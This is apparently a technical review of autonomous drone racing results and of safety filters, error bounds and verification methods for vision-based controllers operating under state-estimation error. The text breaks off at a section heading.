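Variable sensor delay was a problem for a University of Illinois team that went to Abu Dhabi in October 2025 for a later season's qualifying stage. Its software worked in initial tests, but the drone then crashed in an autonomous test flight. The team's adviser, Sayan Mitra, said that "the sensor delay variations were too much", though he didn't say that they caused the crash (Smith, 2025, *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*). The team tried to improve its sensor calibration but ran out of time and didn't qualify.

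The championship took place in January 2026. According to TU Wien Informatics, the teams again flew identical drones and couldn't modify the hardware. They could choose their own control software, so the results concern autonomous racing in general and not learned controllers in particular. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) gives the fastest laps as 12.032 seconds for TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and 12.832 seconds for the Delft team.

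This time a human, world champion MinChan Kim, won the best-of-nine final. He and the TII drone had each won four races when the drone hit a gate and couldn't recover. Khaleej Times' Arabic-language article *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* quotes Aisha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher on the TII team, as saying that Kim could recover after a fall, while her team's drone could not.

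A collision makes state estimation very hard because it can saturate the accelerometers, change the camera's angle and leave the drone pointing away from every gate, all within a fraction of a second. Al Shehhi also said that lighting absent from the training data can affect the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb a drone's sensors until it loses control. In a race between four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and the fourth finished cleanly.

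In the AI Grand Prix, which the defence company Anduril launched in 2026, drones had one camera and no GPS or map, and teams didn't know in advance where the gates would be. Fifteen teams reached the semi-final in California. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that a Kazakh team's drone took off at full speed and crashed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team Remānguys flew slowly instead. Its drone found one gate, passed through it carefully, and only then looked for the next. One of the team's founders compared this to a robot vacuum cleaner going round a flat. This earned the team ninth place and a spot in the final, although it had wrecked two of its four drones by then.

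### Why a fast lap is weak evidence of safety

In each round in Abu Dhabi, teams had two 15-minute slots and only their fastest time counted. Azhari and colleagues say this encouraged risk and led to numerous crashes. A policy that crashes on half its flights has a 97 per cent chance of finishing at least one of five attempts. It could win a time trial like this, where a crash damages little more than the drone, but it would be too dangerous to fly near people.

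The flights are also far too few to establish a low crash rate. After three successes in three flights, the crash rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that a policy crashes less than once in 1,000 flights, a team would need about 3,000 consecutive crash-free flights in conditions like those of the policy's real task.

Racing also tests drift only over very short periods. On its fastest run, the Delft drone passed a gate about every 0.8 seconds, and it had each gate's approximate position stored in memory. A drone inspecting a tunnel or crossing open country might go for minutes without seeing a known landmark. The flights in the hall never produced the position errors that build up over minutes, so they didn't show how the policy would respond to them.

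Finishing times also don't show near misses, since a drone that clears a gate by 1 cm can finish in the same time as one that clears it by 50 cm. Flight logs are more useful because they contain the estimation error and clearance at each gate. Without an external reference, however, a team has to reconstruct both from the same sensors that produced the error.

In MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, the Delft team says it could use its methods to optimise for safety or energy instead of time. A safety reward would probably produce slower flight and wider margins, and slower flight would make saturation less likely. But the policy couldn't learn to avoid faults that its simulator leaves out.

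## Can a safety filter prevent collisions when the estimate is wrong?

Training can't prepare a policy for every fault. A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged and checks each command before it reaches the motors. It passes any command that keeps the vehicle inside a safe set of states and replaces any other with the nearest command that does. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it suits neural networks. But it needs the vehicle's state to predict what a command will do, and it gets the same state estimate as the policy.

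### How the filter changes a command

The designer defines the safe set with a function h of the state, which is zero or positive where the vehicle is safe and negative elsewhere. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at speed v, the wall is d metres away, and the drone can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes v²/10 metres, so a suitable function is

h = d − v²/10

Here h is the distance the drone would have to spare after stopping. At 5 m/s it needs 2.5 m to stop, so at 4 m from the wall, h is 1.5 m.

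A control barrier function (CBF) limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The less distance the drone has to spare, the more slowly it may use it up, and at h = 0 it may not use any. For a computer that works in steps, *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the equivalent condition that h at the next step must be at least (1 − λ) times h now. With λ = 0.1, the drone can use up at most a tenth of its spare distance per step.

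In most vehicle models ḣ depends linearly on the command u, so the condition takes the form

a(x) + b(x)u ≥ 0

The term b(x) is the effect of the command on ḣ, and a(x) contains everything else, including αh. The filter outputs the command that satisfies this inequality and differs least from the policy's.

For the drone, let u be its acceleration towards the wall and α be 2 per second. The condition becomes u ≤ 5(2h/v − 1). At 5 m/s and 4 m from the wall, the drone must brake at 2 m/s² or more. If the policy commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards the wall, the filter outputs braking at 2 m/s² instead.

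### The same filter with a wrong estimate

Now suppose the drone is 0.5 m/s faster than its estimate and 0.5 m closer to the wall. When the estimate reaches 5 m/s and 2.5 m, the filter calculates h = 0 and commands full braking. The drone is actually moving at 5.5 m/s with 2 m left, and it needs 3 m to stop. It hits the wall at 3.2 m/s, even though every command up to full braking satisfied the CBF condition at the estimated state.

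To be safe, the drone has to start braking earlier:

| What the drone allows for | Estimated distance at which full braking must start |
| --- | --- |
| No error | 2.5 m |
| Wall up to 0.5 m closer | 3.0 m |
| Also up to 0.5 m/s faster | 3.5 m |
| Also measurements 0.1 s old | 4.1 m |

A speed error adds more to the stopping distance at higher speeds. At 10 m/s, the same 0.5 m/s error would add 1.0 m, twice as much as at 5 m/s.

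If the estimate places the drone too close to an obstacle, the drone only brakes too early. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) therefore tested errors in the dangerous direction. They simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor and shifted its estimate so that the robot always seemed further inside the safe set than it was. With a standard control barrier function (CBF), the robot left the safe set at errors as small as 0.1.

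### Adding a margin at the estimate

Point-based filters still evaluate a and b at the estimate, but they require the sum to exceed a margin instead of zero.

The measurement-robust CBF comes from Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Its condition is

a(x̂) + b(x̂)u ≥ ε(Lₐ + L_b|u|)

where ε is the error bound, and Lₐ and L_b limit how steeply a and b can change with the state. If the true error never exceeds ε and a command satisfies this condition, the same command satisfies the original condition at the true state.

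The margin is often larger than necessary because the constants must cover the steepest change anywhere in the safe set. For the braking drone at speeds up to 6 m/s, the condition has no solution once the estimated distance falls below about 4.3 m, although 3.5 m is enough to stop. The margin also grows with the size of the command. If |b(x̂)| is smaller than εL_b, a stronger command can't help, because it adds more to the margin than to the left-hand side.

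Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot, that learned to estimate its position and tilt from 800 labelled camera images. With an assumed error bound of ε = 0.2, their filter kept the tilt within its limits and a standard filter didn't. The largest error on the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the bound. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later tested the approach on a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera.

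A fixed ε suits learned perception poorly because the perception error can rise sharply in unfamiliar conditions. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) increase ε when a separate measure of the network's uncertainty rises. They trained a simulated car's lidar network on small round obstacles, then tested it on larger square, triangular and star-shaped ones. A standard filter allowed collisions in 18 per cent of 1,000 runs, and the adaptive margin allowed none. The car got stuck in 3.9 per cent of runs with one uncertainty measure and 66.3 per cent with another.

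The better-performing measure gave a range for the obstacle's distance that contained the true distance only about a fifth of the time. The car still avoided every collision, so the lack of collisions isn't evidence that the bound was correct.

Nanayakkara and colleagues start from the error in the command, which is at most sε for a filtered controller whose steepest slope is s. Their robust CBF uses the margin

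γ₁|b(x̂)| + γ₂|b(x̂)|²

with two positive constants that the designer chooses. While sε is at most γ₁, the vehicle stays in the original safe set. For larger errors, the guarantee covers only a larger set:

h ≥ −(sε − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α)

If s = 10, the other constants are 1 and h is in metres, an error of 0.1 does not take the vehicle past the boundary. An error of 0.2 could take it 0.25 m past, and an error of 0.4 could take it 2.25 m past.

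This filter can compute commands without knowing ε, and it always has a solution if the commands are unlimited. But raising γ₁ and γ₂ too far makes the filtered command change more abruptly, which increases s and can reduce the error the vehicle tolerates. A steep neural policy also increases s. Even when large constants work, they can interfere with the vehicle's task. With both set to 2 and a small error, the robot in the corridor stayed near the middle and hardly followed its path.

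In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust the two constants during operation. At every step, their filter samples states within the error bound, calculates the command it would give at each, and chooses the constants that keep the enlarged set as small as possible. They tested it on a tracked robot that had to pass two obstacles on a raised platform using visual-inertial odometry. The error bound came from the estimator's covariance, so an overconfident estimator would have made the margin too small.

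The adaptive filter kept the robot safe. With the margin set to zero, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over. Another version based its margin on the distance from the boundary but not on the current uncertainty. It had been safe in simulation but violated the limits on the real robot.

All these margins depend on the values of a and b at a single point, the estimate. In obstacle avoidance, the filter typically works well when the error is small and allows more collisions as the error grows.

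### One command for every possible state

Set-based filters require a command that is safe for every state s in the error set:

a(s) + b(s)u ≥ 0 for every s within the error bound of x̂

For the braking drone, this gives exactly the 3.5 m in the table, because full braking is the best command whatever the true distance and speed are.

The error set contains infinitely many states, so a computer can't check them one by one. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, solve this in three steps:

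1. Each possible state gives a pair of values, a(s) and b(s). Together the pairs form a shape.
2. If a command satisfies the condition for two pairs, it also satisfies it for any weighted average of them. Filling in the shape's hollows therefore doesn't exclude any safe command.
3. The filter encloses the filled shape in a polygon or an ellipsoid. A standard technique called duality then turns the infinite list of conditions into a small optimisation problem.

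The duality filter is exact except for the gap between the shape and its enclosure. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, the measurement-robust control barrier function has no solution, although a command of 2 is safe for every possible state. In another, it has no solution for errors above 0.1, while the duality filter stayed safe at every error they tested.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, use reachability analysis instead of a CBF. Before deployment, a computer calculates a value V for every state on a grid. V is zero or positive if some sequence of commands can keep the vehicle safe against the worst disturbances. During operation, the filter calculates

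Φ(u) = the smallest V(next state) over every possible state and disturbance

It passes the policy's command if Φ is zero or positive, and otherwise outputs the command with the largest Φ.

In a simulation, an aircraft taxied along a runway and estimated its position from tiny camera images that an attacker had altered. It left the runway when unfiltered but stayed on it with the GUARDIAN safety filter. At one point the set of possible states extended past the runway's edge, but steering fully right moved all of them in a safe direction. The safety proof holds only when one control direction is safe for every possible state, and it covers only vehicles with a single control input. The filter's grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

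An obstacle in the middle of the path often has no common safe direction. Suppose a drone approaches a pillar that could be slightly to the left or right of its path, and a positive u steers right. Close to the pillar, the two conditions might be

−1 + u ≥ 0 (pillar on the left)

−1 − u ≥ 0 (pillar on the right)

The first condition requires steering right and the second requires steering left, so no steering command satisfies both. Further away, with +0.5 in place of −1, any u between −0.5 and 0.5 is acceptable. The filter then permits only gentle steering, which prevents the drone from committing to either side. If the drone can brake, it may stop in front of the pillar, although it could have passed safely on either side by turning earlier.

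### A comparison on a drone and a walking robot

The distinction between point-based and set-based filters comes from Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, who propose two filters that combine the approaches. The drift-measurement-robust CBF (DMR-CBF) uses the worst value of a over the error set but evaluates b only at the estimate:

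min a(s) + b(x̂)u ≥ 0

If the estimate puts the pillar on the left, this filter steers right. It can fail only if the command has a worse effect at the true state than at the estimate, as it would if the pillar were really on the right.

After choosing a command, the filter can check for this by testing whether

min a(s) + min b(s)u ≥ 0

with both minima over the whole error set. If so, the command satisfies the CBF condition at the true state, and the filter has a certificate for that command. If not, the command may still be safe, but there is no proof. Near the pillar, steering right at u = 1 gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the check fails just where the drone has to choose a side.

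The neural measurement-robust CBF (NMR-CBF) replaces the worst-case calculation with a network that outputs the margin. The network first learns to copy the DMR-CBF's margin. Further training in simulated flights penalises collisions, large changes to the original command and unnecessarily large margins. This filter has no certificate, because nothing prevents the network from outputting too small a margin.

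Rober and colleagues ran each filter 1,000 times per setting on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. The quadrotor had to fly past an obstacle with a 25 cm radius while staying within its attitude and altitude limits. The parameter ε sets the size of the estimation errors. A run counts as unsafe if the quadrotor violates its safety limits, and as timed out if it stays safe but doesn't reach the goal in time.

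| Filter | Unsafe at ε = 0.10 | Unsafe at ε = 0.30 | Timed out at ε = 0.30 | Computing time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Standard CBF | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust CBF, both constants 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust CBF, both constants 1.0 | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive robust CBF | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
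| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

At the larger error, the adaptive filter was hardly safer than a standard CBF. The duality filter was as safe as the two new filters, and its indecisive behavior added little time in these tests: its successful runs averaged 4.68 seconds, against 4.56 for the NMR-CBF. Computing time is the bigger obstacle. The Delft racing drone's controller has 2 ms to compute each command. On the desktop computer used in the tests, the duality filter would take more than 20 times that long, and the DMR-CBF would take slightly more than 2 ms.

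Indecision was a bigger problem in a simpler planar task, where the duality filter was slow to reach the goal and often timed out. GUARDIAN timed out frequently and also allowed collisions, because its assumption of a common safe direction doesn't hold in that task. GUARDIAN's grid was too large to compute for the quadrotor.

With no unsafe runs in 1,000, the true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The simulated errors were also easy, since each run had a constant bias within the bound the filter assumed. The network was trained on constant biases too. The results therefore show which filters make good use of a correct bound, but not what happens when the error drifts during a flight or exceeds the bound.

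In a test with real drift, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot walked past two obstacles using odometry from its motor encoders and IMU, without a camera or external positioning. The odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18 per cent, so after 3 m an obstacle ahead could be 54 cm closer than estimated. Rober and colleagues also added a sideways bias of 15 cm.

With a standard CBF, 7 of 10 runs were safe. The robot hit the first obstacle once, when the bias put its estimate on the wrong side, and the second obstacle twice, after drift had built up. With the NMR-CBF, all 10 runs were safe. If the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would fall among the standard filter's runs about 11 per cent of the time. Rober and colleagues had measured the drift beforehand and set the error bound to grow during each run to cover it. This approach requires knowing the bound in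 advance.

In all the experiments above, the filters corrected commands from simple hand-designed controllers. The measurement-robust and set-based conditions apply to commands from any source, so their guarantees should carry over to a neural policy. The policy may not perform as well, though, because frequent interventions by the filter can put the vehicle in states that did not occur in training.

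### Filters for a delayed state

If a measurement is late, the filter can first predict the current state and then apply the CBF condition to the prediction. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (2020) develops this method for epidemics, but it also suits vehicles. If the prediction is exact, the safety guarantee is the same as without delay. Any prediction error acts like a bounded disturbance to the command, and the guarantee has to allow for it.

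In the braking example, a measurement that is 0.1 s old adds 0.55 m to the required distance. At an estimated 5 m/s, 0.5 m of that is movement since the measurement, which the filter can calculate. Only the other 5 cm, which comes from the speed error, is uncertain. Predicting the movement lets the filter use a smaller margin when the drone is moving slowly, but it doesn't let the drone brake later at 5 m/s.

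For slow motors, *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) applies the safety condition to the state predicted for when the command takes effect, and adds a margin for prediction errors. If the total delay is 0.15 s instead of the assumed 0.1 s, the braking drone travels up to 28 cm further than expected.

A safety filter can't predict how other objects will move from the vehicle's own commands. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) points out that earlier delay-compensating filters did not account for this motion. An obstacle approaching at 2 m/s gets 20 cm closer in 0.1 s, so the filter needs either a forecast of that motion or a margin for it.

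### When no command is safe

The filter's optimisation problem sometimes has no solution. Suppose the braking drone is flying at 5 m/s and its estimated distance to the obstacle is 3 m. It needs 3.5 m to guarantee a stop, so even full braking fails the set-based condition. The drone may well stop in time, since it would need only 2.5 m if the estimate were exact, but the filter can't guarantee it.

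Many designs add a slack variable, a number that relaxes the condition but carries a large penalty. The filter then outputs a command that violates the condition as little as possible. Yun and Azizan use a slack variable, as do Dean and colleagues, who acknowledge that the relaxed filter doesn't necessarily keep the vehicle safe.

The slack variable gives a sensible result with the wall, because full braking violates the condition least, but it can give a dangerous one with the pillar. Steering right reduces the violation if the pillar is on the left, but increases it by the same amount if the pillar is on the right. Not steering gives the smallest worst-case violation, so a filter that controls only the steering sends the drone straight at the pillar.

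A filter can also run out of safe commands after working correctly for a while. Tan and colleagues list as an open problem how to guarantee that a safe command now will leave another one available later. Drift makes this harder. Suppose a drone hovers in the middle of a tunnel 3 m wide, with a position error bound that starts at 0.5 m and grows by 0.1 m per second. After 10 seconds the error set reaches both walls, even if the drone has not moved, and moving away from one wall would bring it closer to the other.

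Narrow openings cause the same problem sooner. The KAIST drone's average position error in Abu Dhabi was almost as large as its clearance in the gates. A bound covering its largest errors would probably have exceeded that clearance, so a set-based filter using that bound would have rejected every path through a gate. To let the drone through, a filter would need a bound that shrinks when the gate comes into view, as the drone's error tended to. It would also need a fallback, such as stopping or landing, for when the bound doesn't shrink.

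## Where does a trustworthy error bound come from?

A safety filter needs an error bound ε that holds in flight. The covariance from the vehicle's estimator is a poor source for ε because it often badly understates the true error. Engineers instead measure perception errors where they know the true state. They then need a reason to believe the errors will be no larger elsewhere.

### Staying close to the training data

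One such reason is smoothness. If a camera network locates a drone to within 5 cm at one spot, it will probably do about as well a few centimetres away. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, from 2019, turns this into a bound. Let R₀ be the largest error at the training states, d the distance to the nearest training state, and S the most the error can change per metre. Then

error ≤ R₀ + S·d

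To estimate S, engineers sample the error densely around each training state, take the steepest slope they find, and add an allowance for the gaps between samples.

The bound helps only if d stays small, and d itself depends on the error, because a wrong estimate pushes the vehicle off its path. Let D be the distance from the training data that the vehicle would reach with perfect perception, and Φ the largest factor by which the controller turns perception error into deviation. Then d ≤ D + Φ × error, and combining the two inequalities gives

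error ≤ (R₀ + S·D)/(1 − SΦ)

This holds if SΦ is below 1 and the vehicle stays where the slope limit applies. (The paper prints D in place of S·D, but its own inequalities give S·D.)

With R₀ = 5 cm, S = 0.2, D = 0.5 m and Φ = 2, the error stays below 25 cm and the vehicle stays within 1 m of its training data. At Φ = 4, the limits rise to 75 cm and 3.5 m, and at Φ = 5 there is no bound. The paper therefore constrains the controller's design to keep Φ small, which makes path-following less exact. It also proves that, for one class of systems, a limit on Φ is necessary to guarantee stability, because once SΦ reaches 1, some error function with slope S makes the loop unstable.

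The main test used 800 by 600 pixel dashboard images from the CARLA driving simulator and modelled the vehicle as a simple mass. The constrained controller kept the vehicle close to the training data, while controllers designed without the constraint, including a standard LQG controller, drove it away from that data until perception failed.

The proof assumes known linear dynamics and an image that depends only on the state, so changes in lighting need a separate allowance. Dense sampling also requires many more samples as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with ten points per dimension needs 100 samples around each training state in two dimensions and a million in six.

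*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a different error, the gap between a neural network's commands and those of the conventional controller it imitates. The proof assumes that the network receives the true state, so a vehicle that runs such a network on an estimated state would also need a bound on the estimation error.

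### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction relies on ranking instead of smoothness. An engineer collects n perception errors on data that the network never trained on and sorts them. For a coverage of 1 − α, the bound ε is the error with rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 199 errors and 95 per cent coverage, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the bound ε is the 190th smallest error. A new error from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being in the lowest 190 places. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, so the method can handle the skewed or many-peaked errors of learned perception.

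"The same conditions" means that the calibration errors and the new error must be exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as having a joint distribution that doesn't change with reordering. Errors from 199 images of one sunny flight aren't exchangeable with an error from a later flight in fog.

The 95 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and about one set in 25 gives true coverage below 92 per cent. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* uses a stricter rule that limits this risk. To be 95 per cent sure of at least 95 per cent coverage, the engineer would take the 195th smallest error instead of the 190th.

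A safety filter needs the bound to hold for a whole flight, and the chance of at least one failure can grow with each image. Suppose each image has a 1 per cent chance of producing an error above ε. The union bound adds these chances without assuming anything about how they are related. Over 200 images, it puts the chance of a failure at no more than 200 per cent, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100 per cent. A camera running at 90 images a second takes that many in 2.2 seconds. If the errors were independent, ε would hold through all 200 images on only 13 per cent of flights. For the union bound to guarantee a 99 per cent chance that ε holds over 200 images, each image could have at most a 0.005 per cent chance of failure, and the ranking rule would then need at least 19,999 calibration errors.

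Engineers can avoid the sum by ranking whole flights. They make 199 flights, note the largest error in each, and take the 190th smallest of these as the bound. It holds throughout a new flight with 95 per cent probability, no matter how the errors within a flight depend on each other. It also covers drift, up to the length of the calibration flights. But a flight of several minutes counts as a single data point, and each flight needs an external reference for the true state.

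### How a controller spoils its own calibration

Suppose an engineer calibrates a drone's perception, finds ε = 0.3 m, and gives the safety filter a margin of 0.3 m. The filter now keeps the drone further from the walls, where the camera sees less texture, and the errors grow. If each metre of margin adds half a metre to the 95 per cent error, repeatedly recalibrating and matching the margin to the new ε gives 0.45 m, then 0.525 m, approaching 0.6 m. If each metre of margin added more than a metre of error, ε would keep growing.

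*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, a change in the data caused by the system's own controller. In its example, other moving agents react differently to a vehicle once it becomes more cautious. The proposed remedy is to find a margin at which the data stop shifting, like the 0.6 m above.

According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), earlier conformal methods for perception-based control require exchangeable data and so don't cover such shifts. Adaptive versions, which adjust the bound as new errors come in, can track a shift but generally give no probabilistic guarantee for the controller. They also suit an isolated vehicle poorly, because it never receives measurements of its errors.

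*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes another option, which is to assume a limit on the shift and enlarge ε to match. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most 4 percentage points between calibration and flight. Calibrating for 99 per cent coverage then still gives 95 per cent in flight, and with 199 errors ε becomes the 198th smallest. If the shift could be 5 points, no finite ε would guarantee 95 per cent.

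However, these methods require knowing that limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes their limited practical use to the difficulty of comparing distributions, especially in high-dimensional spaces. Its own method makes the limit a controller setting that restricts how far a new policy may depart from the old one. This handles changes caused by the policy, but not changes in the environment, such as fog.

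A single ε must also cover the places where perception is worst. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lets the bound vary with the state. On mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the set of states the car might reach was much smaller with these bounds than with bounds that varied only with time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds a genetic algorithm that divides the state space to make the bounds as tight as possible.

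The methods in these two papers check a system before deployment, when the software can go through every state. In flight, a filter would have to use its state estimate to look up the bound, and a bad estimate could lead it to use the bound for the wrong region.

### Working backwards from what the controller tolerates

An engineer can also start by asking how much error the controller can tolerate. Suppose the earlier drone, which brakes at 5 m/s², starts braking fully when its estimated distance from a wall falls to 4 m. At 5 m/s it needs 2.5 m to stop, so the estimate can exceed the true distance by up to 1.5 m. At 6 m/s it needs 3.6 m, so the estimate can exceed the true distance by only 0.4 m.

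A perception contract writes down such allowances for every state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map from each true state to a set of permitted perception outputs, with two conditions:

- Correctness: if every output is in the permitted set, the controller keeps the vehicle safe.
- Conformance: the real perception module's outputs are always in the permitted set, in all the environments that the contract covers.

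An engineer can prove correctness without looking at any images, but conformance depends on the camera, the network and the weather, and researchers check it by testing.

A vehicle in flight can't look up its contract because it doesn't know its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore work backward from a perception output to the set of true states that could have produced it, pick the riskiest one, and let the controller act on that. In practice, they learned this set from about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states with a Bayesian neural network, rather than deriving it from a contract. The network's weights are random, so repeated runs give a spread of answers.

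They tested the method in CARLA on a car following another car in its lane, with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 combinations. With ordinary detection networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. Those 33 runs took 2.8 per cent longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

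According to the logs, the true state was outside the learned set at some point in each of the 12 runs that stayed unsafe. The safety proof requires the set to contain the true state at all times, but on separate test data the set did so 91.2 per cent of the time.

The proof also assumes that engineers can rank states by risk, so that any command that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. That works for braking, because a car that brakes in time for a near obstacle also brakes in time for a far one, but not for steering around a pillar that might be slightly to the left or right.

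*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models the whole control loop with ranges of probabilities instead of using a hard accuracy bound. It verifies this model, then separately checks whether the model fits the place where the vehicle will operate. The resulting guarantee is a probability of safety with a confidence level.

### Proofs about networks and images

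A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so software can prove limits on its output. The GUARDIAN filter from Rober and colleagues does this for every image it receives. It assumes that an attacker has changed each pixel by no more than a known amount, and builds its bound in three steps:

1. It forms the set of all original images that could have led to the received one.
2. Verification software finds linear functions that lie above and below the network's output for every image in that set. These give a range of possible estimates.
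3. It widens the range by the largest error that the network makes on unaltered images.

Computing the bound and running the filter took a total of 32 ms per step on runway images of just 8 by 16 pixels. In another test, a vehicle measured its distance from four landmarks, and the bound correctly widened where the landmarks' arrangement made the measurements less informative.

Step 2 is a proof, but the number in step 3 comes from calibration. If nobody tampers with the images, GUARDIAN's ε is entirely measured error.

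A bound on each pixel also describes ordinary camera motion badly, because a slight tilt can change every pixel. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead describes images through the objects in them. For Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm, the software starts from a range of joint angles, such as 45° to 50°. It calculates how far each link could move in the image, uses this to bound the value of every pixel, and passes those bounds through the control network to get a range of commands. The equations of motion then give a range of next states, and the process repeats. This method needs no separate ε, because the perception error is already part of the calculation.

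The method handled colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels and gave useful results for several time steps before the ranges became loose. At the largest size, bounding the image alone took up to 26 seconds per step. The Delft racing drone's gate-finding network receives nearly 15 times as many pixels, 90 times a second. The method also needs a scene made of known objects that move in known ways, which is easier to provide in a simulator than in a natural setting such as a forest.

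A learned model of the camera can replace the list of objects. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) verifies the controller against every observation that such a model can generate. The proof covers only those observations, so someone must still show that the real camera never produces others. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) avoids images by assuming a bound on perception error, which someone else must supply. Its guarantees are much tighter than those of earlier tools for checking neural controllers.

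### Bounds that widen on unfamiliar input

All these methods have trouble with conditions that nobody sampled or modelled. ATOM-CBF, from Yun and Azizan, increases the error bound ε with a score for how unfamiliar the input is. During calibration, the software divides each error by its score and keeps the largest ratio. In flight, it multiplies that ratio by the current score. If the largest ratio was 5 cm per unit of score, a familiar input with a score of 2 gives a bound of 10 cm, and an unfamiliar one with a score of 12 gives 60 cm.

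The largest ratio can come from a few odd calibration points where the score is close to zero. Yun and Azizan discard points whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average. With this filter, their simulated car reached its goal in 96.1 per cent of runs. When they kept almost all the points, it reached its goal in only 28.3 per cent and got stuck in the rest. The car did not collide under either setting, so the choice mostly affected how useful it was.

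They also tested a simulated four-legged robot in fog, with a cube as the obstacle. The robot's network had trained only on spheres in clear air. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with a standard filter and in none with ATOM-CBF. It had no goal to reach in this test, so excess caution did not worsen its result.

No theorem guarantees that the error bound extends from familiar to unfamiliar input. The method assumes that the ratio of error to score stays below its calibration maximum in fog, and a network that made a large error with a low score would break that assumption.

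### Moving to where perception is better

The other methods treat the bound as fixed for a given state or image. A vehicle can also choose a route along which the bound is small. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) designs the route and the controller's response to measurements together, so it doesn't rely on the separation principle.

The method compresses each camera image into a few numbers that are useful for control. It then fits a smooth curve over the errors that this compression causes at different states. The curve is the bound, although the fit allows a few errors above it. An optimiser then searches for a path and feedback gains. For each candidate, it calculates a tube around the path that contains every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay under the curve, and it requires the whole tube to be clear of obstacles. It also penalises wide tubes, which favours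 paths through places where the curve is low. The model includes a delay of one time step for image processing.

In one test, a simulated car crossed a car park using an overhead camera whose view of the middle was almost completely blocked. The planned path went around the blocked area, while a certainty-equivalent controller spent longer in it. The table gives the share of 750 runs in which the car broke a safety limit.

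| Task | VISION-SLS | Certainty equivalence | Seeks information, no safety margins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point moving between light and dark areas | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Car | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Quadrotor | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid robot | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |

The last column shows that seeking better measurements doesn't replace a margin. On the quadrotor, information-seeking narrowed the tube but didn't change the result. The humanoid had no camera, and its measurements were equally good everywhere, so moving could not improve them.

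The car broke a limit in 1.6 per cent of runs. This would never happen if all the assumptions held, so at least one presumably failed in those runs. It may have been the assumption that the curve always covers the error. The curve covered the error at 91.4 per cent of test states when fitted to 50 calibration points, and at 99 per cent when fitted to 500. Using 1,500 points did not improve coverage further.

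Leeman and colleagues say that the curve is most reliable near its calibration data, and that a new environment requires a new curve but not a new network. They also drove a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, through an office using its onboard camera. It stayed inside its tube on all three runs, but three runs are too few to estimate its failure rate reliably.

### Are bounds from data guarantees?

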